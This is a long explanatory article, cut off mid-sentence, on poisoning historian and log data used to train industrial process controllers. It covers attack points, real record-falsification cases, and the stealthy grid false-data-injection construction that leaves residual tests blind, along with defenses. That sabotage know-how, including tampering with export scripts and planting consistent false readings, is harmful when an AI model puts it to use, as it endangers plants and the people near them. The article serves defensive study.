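# Poisoned Plant Records: False Data in Historians and Operating Logs Used to Train Process Controllers

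## How does recorded plant data become a controller?

An industrial controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a plant, such as the level in a tank or the temperature of a reactor, and adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to hold the process at its targets. Most large plants also run a historian, a database that stores time-stamped readings, targets and control actions for years. Plants set up these databases for reporting and troubleshooting, but engineers now also use the data to design new controllers or train them with machine learning.

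Some of the stored records may be false. Data poisoning means changing the data used to build a model or controller so that it behaves incorrectly, and in a plant the controller moves physical equipment. Research on the problem is split among three fields that seldom cite each other: false measurements in power grids, controller design from recorded data, and machine learning from fixed sets of records. All three have to account for the many steps in which data is handled between the instrument and the finished controller.

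### From sensor to training set

SWaT is a scaled-down water purification plant that researchers built to study the security of control systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Adversarial Attack and Defense in Industrial Control Systems* (2024) describes its first stage. A transmitter called LIT101 measures the water level in a raw-water tank and sends the reading over a field network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that sets the valves and pumps. The plant periodically writes the measurements and actuator settings to a historian server.

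Most plants also have a server between the PLCs and the historian. It runs SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system operators use to monitor and control the plant. The server collects values from many PLCs, shows them on the operators' screens and sends commands back to the PLCs. The historian usually takes its data from this server.

To train a controller, someone first exports the recorded data. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, documented the steps from export to working controller for the air-cooling units of a large commercial data center in China. They exported the operating history from the center's log management system, ran it through automated cleaning, and stored the result as a training set. The cleaning step rescales every temperature so that 1 °C becomes 0 and 40 °C becomes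 1, so a cold-aisle temperature of 25 °C is stored as about 0.62. They used the training set to compute a control policy (a rule that maps readings to actions) and placed it on a server inside the data center. Every five minutes, the server receives fresh readings and writes new fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units.

A sensor reading passes through a transmitter, one or two servers, a database, an export file and a cleaning script before it influences a controller. At every stage, some person or program has permission to change it.

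### What the historian keeps

Each signal in a historian has a name, called a tag, such as LIT101. A plant may have tens of thousands of signals, and most hardly change from one second to the next, so historians thin the data before storing it. One common rule discards a new reading if it lies within a small band around the last reading sent. Another, swinging-door compression, discards readings as long as a straight line between the retained points passes within a set tolerance of every discarded reading.

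Suppose the tank level ripples by 3 mm around a steady value and the tolerance is 5 mm. The historian may then keep one point an hour. An analyst who asks for one row a minute still gets one row a minute, because the historian fills in the rest by linear interpolation:

$$\hat y(t)=y_i+\frac{t-t_i}{t_{i+1}-t_i}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_{i+1}$ are neighboring stored values, $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$ are their times, and $\hat y(t)$ is the exported value at a time $t$ between them. The exported rows lie on a straight line, so the ripple is gone and anyone who estimates the sensor's noise from them will get zero.

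Interpolation can also create false events. If the historian stored a valve as closed at 10:00 and fully open at 10:10, with nothing in between, linear interpolation puts it half open at 10:05, a position it may never have held. The 10:05 row also contains information from 10:10, so in data used to learn cause and effect, the effect may appear slightly before the cause. Historians let engineers mark a tag as stepped, so that the old value holds until the new one arrives, but someone must set this option correctly for each tag.

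Interpolation spreads one false value across many exported rows. If the stored points are at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, a false value at 10:00 changes all 119 one-minute rows from 9:01 to 10:59, and the altered rows join smoothly with their neighbors.

Sampling also loses information. In data sampled every five minutes, a pump that switches on and off every 90 seconds will look like noise or like a slow wave that does not exist.

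Historians also attach a quality flag to each value, typically "good", "uncertain" or "bad". The flag shows the condition of the equipment. A broken wire or a lost connection gives "bad", and a sensor outside its calibrated range may give "uncertain", but a false value that arrives over a working channel is flagged "good". Exports often drop the flag column, and then a level reading that froze for six hours during a network fault looks the same as a tank whose level held steady.

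Plant data contains straight lines, frozen stretches, jumps and gaps even when nobody has falsified it, partly because technicians recalibrate or replace instruments, clocks disagree by a few seconds, and shutdowns leave weeks without data. Anyone looking for false records has to tell them apart from these ordinary irregularities.

### What operators leave behind

Much of a plant's history consists of human decisions. The historian stores a change of setpoint (the target a controller tries to hold) as a step in one tag. A manual valve move appears as a change in the valve's tag while another tag reads "manual". Alarm journals list when each alarm went off, was acknowledged by an operator and cleared. In shift logs, one crew tells the next in free text what happened, and these logs are often the only written record of why it happened.

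These records matter most for start-ups, shutdowns and grade changes (switches from one product specification to another). Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* that operators still largely run these by hand, even in plants where routine operation is automated. Historians therefore hold many records of different operators performing the same maneuver. Those operators are retiring, which is a large part of why companies want to turn their records into software.

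Plants record an operator's action and the reason for it in different places. Suppose an operator holds a valve at 40% for an afternoon because a pump is under repair. The historian records the valve position, and the shift log records the pump repair. If only the historian data reaches the training set, the controller wrongly learns from accurate records that 40% was a sensible response to an ordinary tank level.

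### Four ways to use the records

The oldest use is to fit a model of the plant and then design a controller on the model. For a linear plant the fit is a least-squares problem:

$$(\hat A,\hat B)=\arg\min_{A,B}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\lVert x_{k+1}-Ax_k-Bu_k\rVert^2$$

The vector $x_k$ holds the plant's state at time step $k$ (such as levels and temperatures), $u_k$ holds the control actions at that step, and $T$ is the number of recorded steps. The matrix $A$ describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, $B$ describes how the actions change it, and the hats mark the estimates that best fit the records. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared errors. If false records make a valve's effect look half as large as it is, a controller that relies on $\hat B$ will tend to move the valve too far.

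Direct data-driven control skips the model. Stack the recorded states side by side in a matrix $X_0=[x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}]$, the same states one step later in $X_1=[x_1,\dots,x_T]$, and the actions in $U_0=[u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}]$. The designer wants a matrix $K$ for the control rule $u_k=Kx_k$, and gets it by solving:

$$\text{find } G \text{ such that } X_0G=I \text{ and } \rho(X_1G)<1,\quad\text{then set } K=U_0G$$

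Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $G$ is a matrix of weights that combines recorded moments, and $\rho$ is the spectral radius, the largest magnitude among a matrix's eigenvalues. When $\rho$ is below 1, disturbances die out and the system is stable. The method works because a noise-free linear plant obeys $X_1=AX_0+BU_0$. Multiplying both sides by $G$ turns the right-hand side into $A+BK$, the closed loop formed by the plant and its new controller. The designer can therefore check stability without knowing $A$ or $B$, as long as the records vary enough for a suitable $G$ to exist. Because the records replace the model, an error in them goes directly into the stability check.

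Imitation learning copies what people or older controllers did. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, is ordinary supervised learning:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{k}\lVert\pi_\theta(s_k)-a_k\rVert^2$$

Machine-learning papers use $s_k$ for the state and $a_k$ for the recorded action, where control engineers use $x_k$ and $u_k$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The formula has no term for whether the recorded action was good.

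Offline reinforcement learning does ask. It looks for the policy that would collect the most reward over time, but it has only a fixed set of records to work from and may not try anything out on the plant:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{using only the recorded set } \mathcal D$$

The reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ scores the state and action at step $t$, for instance by how close the temperature is to its target. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as one now. The expectation $\mathbb E$ is the average over everything that might happen under the policy $\pi$, and $\mathcal D$ is the set of recorded states, actions and outcomes.

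Actions that nobody took are difficult to handle because their values can only be guessed. A program that searches for the highest value will tend to choose actions whose values were guessed too high. Most methods therefore penalize departures from the records. For example, Zhan and colleagues' policy objective subtracts the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, so the reinforcement-learning objective includes the behavior-cloning formula as a term.

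### Who builds controllers this way

Zhan and colleagues give the fullest account of a real deployment, which covered two server rooms. They had about 20 months of history for one room, some 180,000 rows at five-minute intervals with 108 signals and actions per row, and 15 months and about 140,000 rows for the other. They used no simulator. The data center's operator first let them control four cooling units per room, then six, then all ten or eleven. Between January and December 2024, their system ran for more than 2,000 hours, cut cooling energy by 14 to 21% compared with the conventional controllers, and broke no temperature limit.

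The logs contain no reward, so the researchers computed one from the fan speeds, valve openings and temperatures in each row, and set the weights of its terms from averages over the same dataset. A false cold-aisle temperature would therefore corrupt the state from which the policy acts, the outcome recorded for the previous row, and the reward used to judge whether the action was good.

Chemical plants and refineries also provide examples, though less has been published about them. The Japanese oil company ENEOS (2024) announced that it and the AI firm Preferred Networks had begun continuous autonomous operation of a crude-oil distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery in January 2024. According to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the unit has 24 key factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor, and the system is more economical and stable than manual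 operation. Preferred Networks says the system predicts future sensor values and the necessary valve operations from past plant data. Predicting valve moves from past valve moves is close to imitation learning, though forecasting sensor values also requires some model of the plant. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports another industrial case, temperature control in a dividing wall column, a distillation column that separates several products in one shell. The developers pre-trained the controller on historical data from manual operation and then fine-tuned it online.

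The "historical logs" in research papers are often synthetic. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) set out to learn start-ups and grade changes from past runs, for plants that have no usable model. Their test data included no operator records and came from simulators of a polymerization reactor and a paper machine. For the reactor, they simulated 100 start-ups under a conventional controller with randomly varied settings, which gave 20,000 rows. The finished controller also ran only in simulation.

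HOFLON is still useful here because its structure is so explicit. At each step $k$ it picks the action

$$a_k^\star=\arg\max_a\;\hat Q(s_k,a)-\lambda_1\,\phi(s_k,a)-\lambda_2\lVert a-a_{k-1}\rVert^2$$

$\hat Q$, the critic, is a regression model that predicts the total discounted reward after action $a$ in state $s_k$. The term $\phi$ measures how unfamiliar the pair of state and action is: a neural network learns to compress recorded pairs and rebuild them, and $\phi$ is its rebuilding error. The last term discourages large jumps from the previous action $a_{k-1}$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. On the reactor HOFLON averaged a reward of 13,044, against 10,135 for the runs it had learned from. (The paper prints the same figures for the paper machine, to the last digit. That has to be a copying slip, and the follow-up work on the reactor suggests that the reactor's numbers are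 the right ones.)

That follow-up, by Chan and colleagues, tested the effect of the familiarity term. In all 100 recorded start-ups the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, which is less than 4% of the 280 to 400 K range the controller may choose from. Without the term, 4 of 15 simulated start-ups failed. With a different kind of critic, 13 of 15 failed when there was no penalty on uncertain predictions, and none failed when the penalty was strong enough. Staying near the records keeps such a controller safe as long as the records are true, but planted rows would also count as familiar.

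Nievas, Espinosa-Leal and colleagues studied what kind of records a learner needs in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control in Manufacturing Processes*. They used press hardening, in which a die shapes a hot metal sheet while cooling it. The controller chooses how long the die stays closed and how long it rests, and a part that comes out above 160 °C counts as defective. They had no access to an industrial plant, so they generated five datasets of 20,000 steps each in a simulator built on models that had earlier been validated experimentally at a pilot plant. The recorded actions came from an earlier learned controller, with 0 to 80% of them replaced by random choices.

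Over 2,500 test parts, also simulated, that earlier controller needed 68,090 seconds and made two defective parts. A policy trained on its unaltered records needed 67,800 seconds and made none. When 40% of the actions in the data were random, the time fell to 67,495 seconds, and at 80% it rose to 72,735. The industry's standard fixed timings took 75,000 seconds. The researchers considered records of them unsuitable for training, because a plant that always does the same thing produces no evidence about alternatives. Records in real historians also tend to be repetitive. Most of the information then comes from the few occasions when someone did something different, so a handful of false records of such occasions could plausibly have a large effect on training.

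Not everyone in the industry accepts that plant records are the best training data. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) prefers them to simulators, arguing that simulators struggle to capture how a chemical process really behaves. Evonik, a German chemicals company, argued the opposite in November 2026, saying that historical data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in. It trained the system now in use at its Marl and Antwerp sites on more than a million simulated operating scenarios. The system advises a human operator, who makes the final decision. Poisoned records have far less opportunity to affect this design, but they still could, because the engineers checked the simulation against real operating data before they trusted it.

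### Poisoned records and false live readings

The more familiar attack on plant data is false data injection, which feeds false measurements to a running system. The controller works properly but responds to a false level reading. The attack has to be under way to do harm. Once the false readings stop, the controller receives the true level again, and the plant can start to recover if nothing has broken.

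To poison records, an intruder needs access to the stored data at some time before training, perhaps only once. The plant is not harmed until the new controller goes into service, possibly months later. From then on, the harm requires no false readings, because the controller responds wrongly to true ones. In HOFLON, for example, the developers export the critic and the familiarity network as a frozen package after training, and the online controller only consults them. Cleaning up the historian afterwards would not change the package, and checks on live sensors would find nothing wrong.

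Zhan and colleagues' system allows new plant data to be collected every few months and used to retrain and fine-tune the policy. New, accurate data may dilute old false records, particularly if training starts from scratch, but each round also gives anyone who can still write to the logs another chance to add false data.

An attack on a running plant can also poison training data, because a historian stores whatever reaches it. The public SWaT dataset covers eleven days of historian records. Researchers attacked the plant on four of those days and labeled them. If a plant's operators never noticed such an attack, its historian would hold the same four days without the label, and the next export would include them.

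## Who can change the records, and has it happened?

Different people control different steps between the instrument and the training set. The technician who calibrates a level transmitter may have no account on the historian, and the analyst who exports the data may never have visited the plant. A record can become false at the sensor or its channel during collection, in the historian, during export and merging, or when someone types it in.

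### Four points of alteration

| Point | Who has access | What they can alter | What they must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collection** (sensor, transmitter, PLC, SCADA server) | Technicians and operators; vendors with remote access; an intruder on the plant network | New readings only, often a few tags at a time; the running plant may receive the same false values | The signal's normal range, and which other readings have to agree with it |
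| **Storage** (historian) | Database administrators; historian vendors and integrators; an intruder who reaches the server, sometimes from the office network | Any tag in any period, including past years, without disturbing the plant | Which tags and periods the designers will use, and how the tags move together |
| **Export** (extraction, cleaning, merging) | Analysts; contractors and AI vendors; outside data suppliers; an intruder on the office network | Values, units, time stamps, labels and the choice of rows, in one copy of the data | The layout and purpose of the dataset, and less about the plant |
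| **Entry** (log sheets, laboratory results, shift notes) | Operators, laboratory staff and contractors; seldom an outsider | Readings taken by hand, test results, the stated reasons for actions | What a believable entry looks like |

A false calibration affects only later readings, and it may make the plant misbehave visibly because the live controller also receives the false values. Someone with write access to the historian can change old readings without disturbing the live plant. Altering an export leaves the original in the historian intact, so comparing the two can expose the change if someone kept both copies.

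The knowledge column matters because plant readings constrain one another. When more water flows into a tank than out, the level has to rise, so a falsified level that stays flat contradicts the inflow and outflow readings. Employees know such relations from daily work, while outsiders have to learn them, and some are doing so. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, summarizing a report by the security firm Dragos, describes several state-aligned groups that collected configuration and alarm files in 2025 to understand how physical processes work.

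Tampering with records during export requires the least knowledge of the process. The data-center team, for example, rescaled temperatures using a range of 1 to 40 °C. If someone changed the 40 to 42 in the script that prepares the training data, while the live controller kept the original scale, the controller would respond to a true 25 °C as it had learned to respond to 26.2 °C. That one change would shift every temperature in the dataset, and every row would still look normal.

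Someone who merges laboratory results with process readings can falsify the dataset without changing any measured value. Suppose a laboratory draws a sample at 10:00 and finishes the analysis at noon. If the merging script matches the result to the noon readings, the training set pairs the product's quality with conditions recorded two hours after the sample was drawn. Analysts also make this mistake by accident, so a deliberate version would be hard to prove.

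### Intruders in controllers and displays

Attackers currently have access to some of the equipment at the collection point. US agencies published a joint warning on August 19, 2026 about industrial controllers exposed to the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). The warning, NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes attackers who can read and write controller memory. The agencies judge the activity to be mainly reconnaissance and preparation. They add that owners who rely on outside service providers may not realize that the providers' remote access exposes their controllers. For this reason, the table lists vendors separately from intruders.

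In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published in April and updated in July, seven agencies report that intruders in an earlier campaign changed controller programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. The victims included water systems, energy companies and local governments, and some suffered disruption and financial loss. False screen values could also have entered a historian, depending on where in the data chain the intruders made the change.

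Some of the program changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could enter an unsafe condition without alerting its operators. This tampering could falsify records by omission. The alarm journal for such a day might contain few or no alarms, and a learning program that counts alarms as penalties would score the day as good.

### Historians in intrusions and advisories

Historians are hard to isolate because engineers and business analysts want the data at their desks. The server therefore commonly needs a connection to the corporate network, according to MITRE's *Data Historian* (2023), an entry in a public catalog of attacks on industrial systems. Many sites also pass data from local historians to a plant-wide one, which adds another copy and another set of accounts. Uri Katz of the security firm Claroty, quoted in Dark Reading's *Vulnerable Historian Servers Imperil OT Networks*,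 says attackers target historians because they sit between the office and plant networks, and could use them to cross from one to the other.

Three intrusions illustrate the interest:

- **Ukraine, December 2016.** Before the attack on the country's power grid, intruders reached three database servers connected to production equipment. Slowik (2018), who analyzed the attack, judged that they were probably historians.
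- **Saudi Arabia, 2017.** Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* recounts the US charges over an intrusion at a refinery. The accused read historical logs on the historian servers to learn about the plant's safety system, then used a historian to get further into the network.
- **United States, by February 2020.** Ransomware at a natural gas compression facility made historians and operator displays unavailable, according to CISA's *Ransomware Impacting Pipeline Operations*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The company shut the pipeline down for about two days.

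In these cases, intruders took information from the historian, used it to reach other systems, or damaged it. The cases show that intruders reach such servers, but not that they rewrite the records stored there. A user account that can read old logs may not have permission to change them.

The published software flaws also vary in what they would allow. CISA's *AVEVA Historian Web Server* describes the flaw closest to record tampering, warning that a user who has already logged in could gain read and write access to the database. That user could be an employee, a contractor or anyone with a stolen password. Rockwell Automation has disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker bypass the login of its FactoryTalk Historian, and notes that the flaw is not on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. Security Arsenal's *Rockwell Historian ME Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports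 that an advisory on another Rockwell product, Historian ME, followed around September 1, 2026.

Other flaws threaten availability. CISA's *AVEVA PI Data Archive* (June 2025) describes flaws that could shut down parts of a widely known historian, and AVEVA's *PI Data Archive* (February 2026) describes one that would let an outsider crash its core services. A crash leaves a gap in the records. If an export interpolates across the gap and drops the quality flags, the person training a controller sees a smooth line, with no sign that data is missing.

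### Plant staff who falsified readings

Insiders made most of the documented falsifications. Employees and contractors at power stations and water plants have altered or invented readings, usually to satisfy a regulator or avoid work, and none of them needed to defeat any security software to do it.

The clearest example for a historian is the Berkshire Power Plant in Massachusetts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Berkshire Power Manager Sentenced* reports that from 2008 to March 2011, employees set the plant's emissions monitors to read about 0.5 parts per million (ppm) too low. They did this to delay repairs and hide that the plant sometimes released more nitrogen oxides than its permit allowed. The constant offset triggered no alarms. The operations manager had an employee remove it before the independent audits in the summers of 2009 and 2010, and the employee restored it afterwards.

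The effect of such an offset on a controller depends on how the designer uses the data. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to predict emissions $e$ from power output $p$. If the true line is $e=a+bp$ and every recorded value is 0.5 ppm low, the fit gives

$$\hat e(p)=(a-0.5)+bp$$

The slope $b$ is still right, so a controller that uses only the change in emissions with power would be unaffected. A controller that looks for the highest output within the permit would set the output too high by $0.5/b$, which is 25 megawatts if each extra megawatt adds 0.02 ppm.

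By 2010 the original offset no longer let the plant run at full power within its permit, and managers told employees to lower the readings further to stay below hourly limits and warning levels. If the largest reductions coincided with the highest emissions, the fitted slope would be wrong too, and would underestimate the pollution from each added megawatt. Such falsification makes the riskiest hours of operation look acceptable, so a program that searches the records for profitable operation within limits would favor them.

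The case came to light through a tip, and an order from the federal energy regulator's enforcement office followed, Utility Dive reports. In March 2017 the plant's owner and operator were ordered to pay $7.25 million. The false readings had continued for more than two years, and two annual audits had not caught them.

Records have also been falsified at water plants, though the public accounts contain less technical detail. The project manager of a wastewater plant in El Reno, Oklahoma, used fraudulent testing and reporting procedures between September 2019 and February 2020, according to Wastewater Digest's *Former Project Manager of El Reno WWTP Violates Clean Water Act* (2022). He worked for Veolia, the contractor that ran the plant for the city. The former superintendent of a large wastewater plant in Sioux City, Iowa, received three months in prison for cheating on environmental tests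 (Wastewater Digest, 2021). In Tennessee, a chief executive received 36 months in prison for fabricating hundreds of discharge reports, according to the title of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chief Executive Officer Sentenced to 36 Months in Prison*.

The water operator in Garden Plain, Kansas, took samples at the treatment plant and falsely certified that they came from other locations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Garden Plain Water Operator Sentenced for Making False Report*. Checking the laboratory's measurements would not have revealed this, because only the recorded locations were false. Anyone who trained a model on those results would have mistaken water quality at the plant for water quality in the town's pipes.

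### Rounds that nobody walked

Nuclear power has the longest public history of false log entries because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigates them. Nuclear plant operators make scheduled tours, called rounds, to inspect equipment and read local gauges, and they record the results in a log. These entries often cover equipment that no networked sensor measures.

On March 1, 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with the computer records of the plant's card-key doors. The operator had logged satisfactory conditions in areas that, according to the door records, he had not entered. The NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992) reports that similar checks then found false entries at Millstone and Oyster Creek, while a check at Haddam Neck had found none by that April. It also reports that two technicians at the Vogtle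 plant in Georgia failed to follow the test procedure on instruments that help shut down the reactor, then made up data for a calibration sheet.

The NRC then had its inspectors look at plants nationwide. In October 1993, it reported in *Verification of Plant Records* that about 30 sites had at least one mismatch between door records and logs. This figure does not measure the rate of fraud, because plants differed in how many doors had card readers and how many entries they checked. Some operators also thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round, so a reading could be genuine even if the name beside it was wrong.

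The same review found that where a shift required several rounds, operators at several plants did the first carefully and the second much less so. At one plant, they could not reasonably have finished the rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep putting on and removing protective clothing. Bad entries of this kind cluster by shift and area, so they would not average out in training data like random noise. Repeating a reading from the previous round also makes the equipment look steadier than it may have been.

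Workers continued to falsify records after plants adopted electronic logs. Between August and October 2016, at least 13 operators at Vogtle entered checks they had not made. An inspection exposed the violations, and the NRC (2018) proposed a $145,000 fine, although it knew of no equipment problem that the missed rounds had concealed. In late 2011, four contract workers at the Farley plant in Alabama logged hourly fire watches that never took place, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*. In August 2024, the NRC cited a technician at the Hatch plant in Georgia for submitting radiation surveys with measurements he had not taken.

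A case at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee is more relevant to controllers that learn from operators, because it happened during a start-up. While restarting a reactor after a 2015 maintenance outage, operators lost control of the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure. The NRC found that their control-room log did not accurately show what happened. Dalton (2020) reports in *US Regulator Fines TVA For Failing To Follow Startup Procedures* that shift managers also failed to check the log, and that the investigation took four years. The penalties, which also covered other violations, totaled $903,471.

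Anyone who trains a controller on past start-ups has to decide which ones were good. If they judge by the operating log, they could include a run like this one among the examples to imitate. The historian's level readings might still be accurate and contradict the log, but only someone who compared the two would notice.

### Has a poisoned record harmed a controller?

None of these incidents, as reported, involves a controller trained on the false data. The falsified readings went to regulators and supervisors, and the intruders interfered with running plants or prepared to do so. The incidents do show that people have the access needed to falsify records and that some have motives to do it.

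An absence of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none has happened. Controllers trained on plant records seem to be uncommon, and the data-center and refinery systems described earlier only began their reported operation in 2024. Attackers would probably have had few opportunities so far, so even a true absence of attacks would be a poor guide to what will happen when there are many such controllers.

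The cause would also be hard to trace. If a controller opens a valve too far, the cause might be poisoned training data, but it might equally be a badly chosen reward, a worn valve or a feed that has changed since training. Operators who dislike its behavior can switch back to the old controller, and then nobody has a strong reason to investigate. Anyone who did investigate would need the exact export the developers trained the controller on and an independent record to compare it with. They would then have to retrain without the suspect rows to see whether the fault disappeared, which they could not do if the developers had kept only the finished controller.

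A little arithmetic shows how much silence is worth. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that at least one such attack has occurred, and $d$ the chance that, if it had, someone would have recognized it and made it public. If no report exists, the odds of $H$ change to

$$\frac{P(H\mid\text{no report})}{P(\text{not }H\mid\text{no report})}=(1-d)\,\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

If $d$ is 10%, a lack of reports lowers the odds by only a tenth. Nobody has measured $d$, but the Berkshire case suggests it could be low. False emissions readings continued there for more than two years despite legal limits, outside auditors and criminal penalties, and a controller's training set usually has no outside auditor.

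## How does false data injection in power grids carry over to training data?

Power engineers have been filtering bad measurements out of grid data since at least 1970. The laws of electricity relate the readings of a grid's meters, so a faulty meter's readings are usually inconsistent with those of neighboring meters. The standard test for bad data measures that inconsistency. If someone falsifies several meters in a way that keeps their readings consistent, the test misses the false readings. The control center then acts on them, and its historian stores them as good data.

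### How a control center tests its meters

A bus is a point in a power grid where lines, generators and customers connect. The state of the grid is the voltage at every bus, including its phase angle. Control centers use state estimation to calculate this state from meter readings. Their staff use the result to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed, and may change a generator's output in response.

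The simplest version uses the DC power flow model, a linear approximation in which the state $x$ consists of $n$ voltage angles. The $m$ meter readings $z$ then obey

$$z=Hx+e$$

The matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and $e$ holds the meters' errors. Grids normally have more meters than unknowns, so no single state fits all the readings exactly. The control center takes the one that fits best in the least-squares sense:

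$$\hat x=(H^\top WH)^{-1}H^\top Wz$$

The diagonal matrix $W$ gives accurate meters more weight. The residual, $r=z-H\hat x$, is the difference between the readings and the values the estimate implies. If its length $\lVert r\rVert$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the control center concludes that some of the data is bad. Engineers choose $\tau$ from the known accuracy of the meters, so that ordinary errors set off the alarm only at an accepted rate, such as 5% of the time. A common response to an alarm is to drop the reading with the largest normalized residual and estimate again.

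### Why agreement defeats the test

The test assumes that bad readings produce large residuals. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that they need not. Suppose an attacker adds a vector $a$ to the readings, and suppose $a=Hc$ for some vector $c$. The estimate becomes

$$\hat x_a=(H^\top WH)^{-1}H^\top W(z+Hc)=\hat x+c$$

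and the new residual is

$$(z+Hc)-H(\hat x+c)=z-H\hat x$$

The false part cancels in the residual, leaving it exactly as it would have been without the attack, so lowering the threshold would not help. But the estimate is off by $c$, which can be as large as the attacker likes.

A grid with one unknown shows this in numbers. Two substations are joined by two parallel lines, and $x$ is the difference in voltage angle between them. Two meters on the first line each read $x$. A third meter, on the second line, reads $2x$, because that line carries twice as much power at the same angle. So $H=(1,1,2)^\top$, and with equally accurate meters the estimate is $\hat x=(z_1+z_2+2z_3)/6$. Let the true value be 0.5 and the meters be free of noise:

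| Added to the readings | Estimate | Residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.517 | (0.083, −0.017, −0.033) | 0.091 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.6 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

If the meters' errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.02 and engineers accept 5% false alarms, the alarm threshold for the residual is 0.049. Falsifying the first meter alone sets off the alarm, though it moves the estimate by only 0.017. Falsifying all three in proportion moves the estimate by 0.1 and leaves the residual at zero.

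The example also suggests a defense. If the attacker cannot change the third meter's reading, then $2c$ must be zero, and so must $c$. The same argument works in a larger grid if the protected meters alone determine the whole state, which takes at least $n$ of them.

Without such protection, an attacker may need to alter only a few meters. Each voltage angle affects only the meters near it, so most entries of $Hc$ are zero when $c$ changes a single angle. In a simulated test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually plant a chosen error in one state variable by altering 10 meters.

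### How realistic is the attack?

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) raised most of the objections themselves, in a longer article under the same title. The attacker has to know $H$, which changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance or equipment fails, and normally only the control center has the current version. Many meters are in physically protected substations. The DC model becomes inaccurate for large grids. Experienced operators may also notice a problem that the test fails to detect.

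Later work has weakened the objection about the DC model. The more accurate AC model replaces $Hx$ with a nonlinear function $h(x)$, and the corresponding false vector is $a=h(\hat x+c)-h(\hat x)$. With this vector added to the measurements, the residual at the shifted state $\hat x+c$ equals the residual before the attack. Because the estimator minimizes the residual, its final residual is the same or smaller.

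Attackers may not need to know $H$ either. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, point out that a residual test only measures how far the readings lie from the set of physically possible ones, so false readings close to that set pass however the attacker produced them. To demonstrate this, they reconstructed the set from historical measurements, using a neural network with the general form of the AC equations built in, and tested the method on simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses. The built-in physics matters because an ordinary network can reproduce every genuine reading and still generate impossible ones when someone shifts its internal state.

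*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) shows how to detect attacks learned from historical data by their lack of meter noise. A network trained to minimize squared error tends toward the average reading for each situation, and averages contain little noise. The false readings therefore fit the grid model too well, which leaves an unusually small residual. The usual test, which raises an alarm only when the residual is too large, detected three such attacks at most 5% of the time on simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids. A test that also raises an alarm when the residual is too small detected them up to 99% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms.

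The study excluded attackers who know about the second threshold. The test would not catch the original 2009 attack, because adding $Hc$ to genuine readings leaves the noise in them unchanged, so the residual is neither too large nor too small.

Another defense is to keep changing what the attacker has to match. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) used a pool of neural-network detectors instead of one, and detected up to 94.2% of attacks designed to fool both the residual test and a learned detector. Adding deliberate changes to the grid's physical properties, which make the attacker's knowledge of $H$ out of date, raised the figure above 99%.

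The 2009 result shows that false readings can pass the residual test, which matters for anyone who later trains on them. The objections about access and alert operators still apply to live attacks, and the result is not evidence that such attacks are easy.

### From the live test to the training set

If false readings are stored as good data, they can mislead operators when they are injected and then mislead a controller trained on them years later, without further action by the attacker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of 50 studies, Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026) call this a cross-phase attack path and consider it under-explored. An earlier review of grid research, *Data Poisoning* (2024), also described some overlap between false data injection and training-data poisoning, although researchers mostly use separate terms for them.

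Whether a stored injection harms the learner depends on how it varies over time. The estimator in the example handles each moment separately, so the attacker may choose a different error $c_k$ at every time step $k$ and pass the test every time. Now let an engineer fit the model $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$ to the stored states $\tilde x_k=x_k+c_k$, where $u_k$ are the control actions. The true $A$ and $B$ fit these records with an error of

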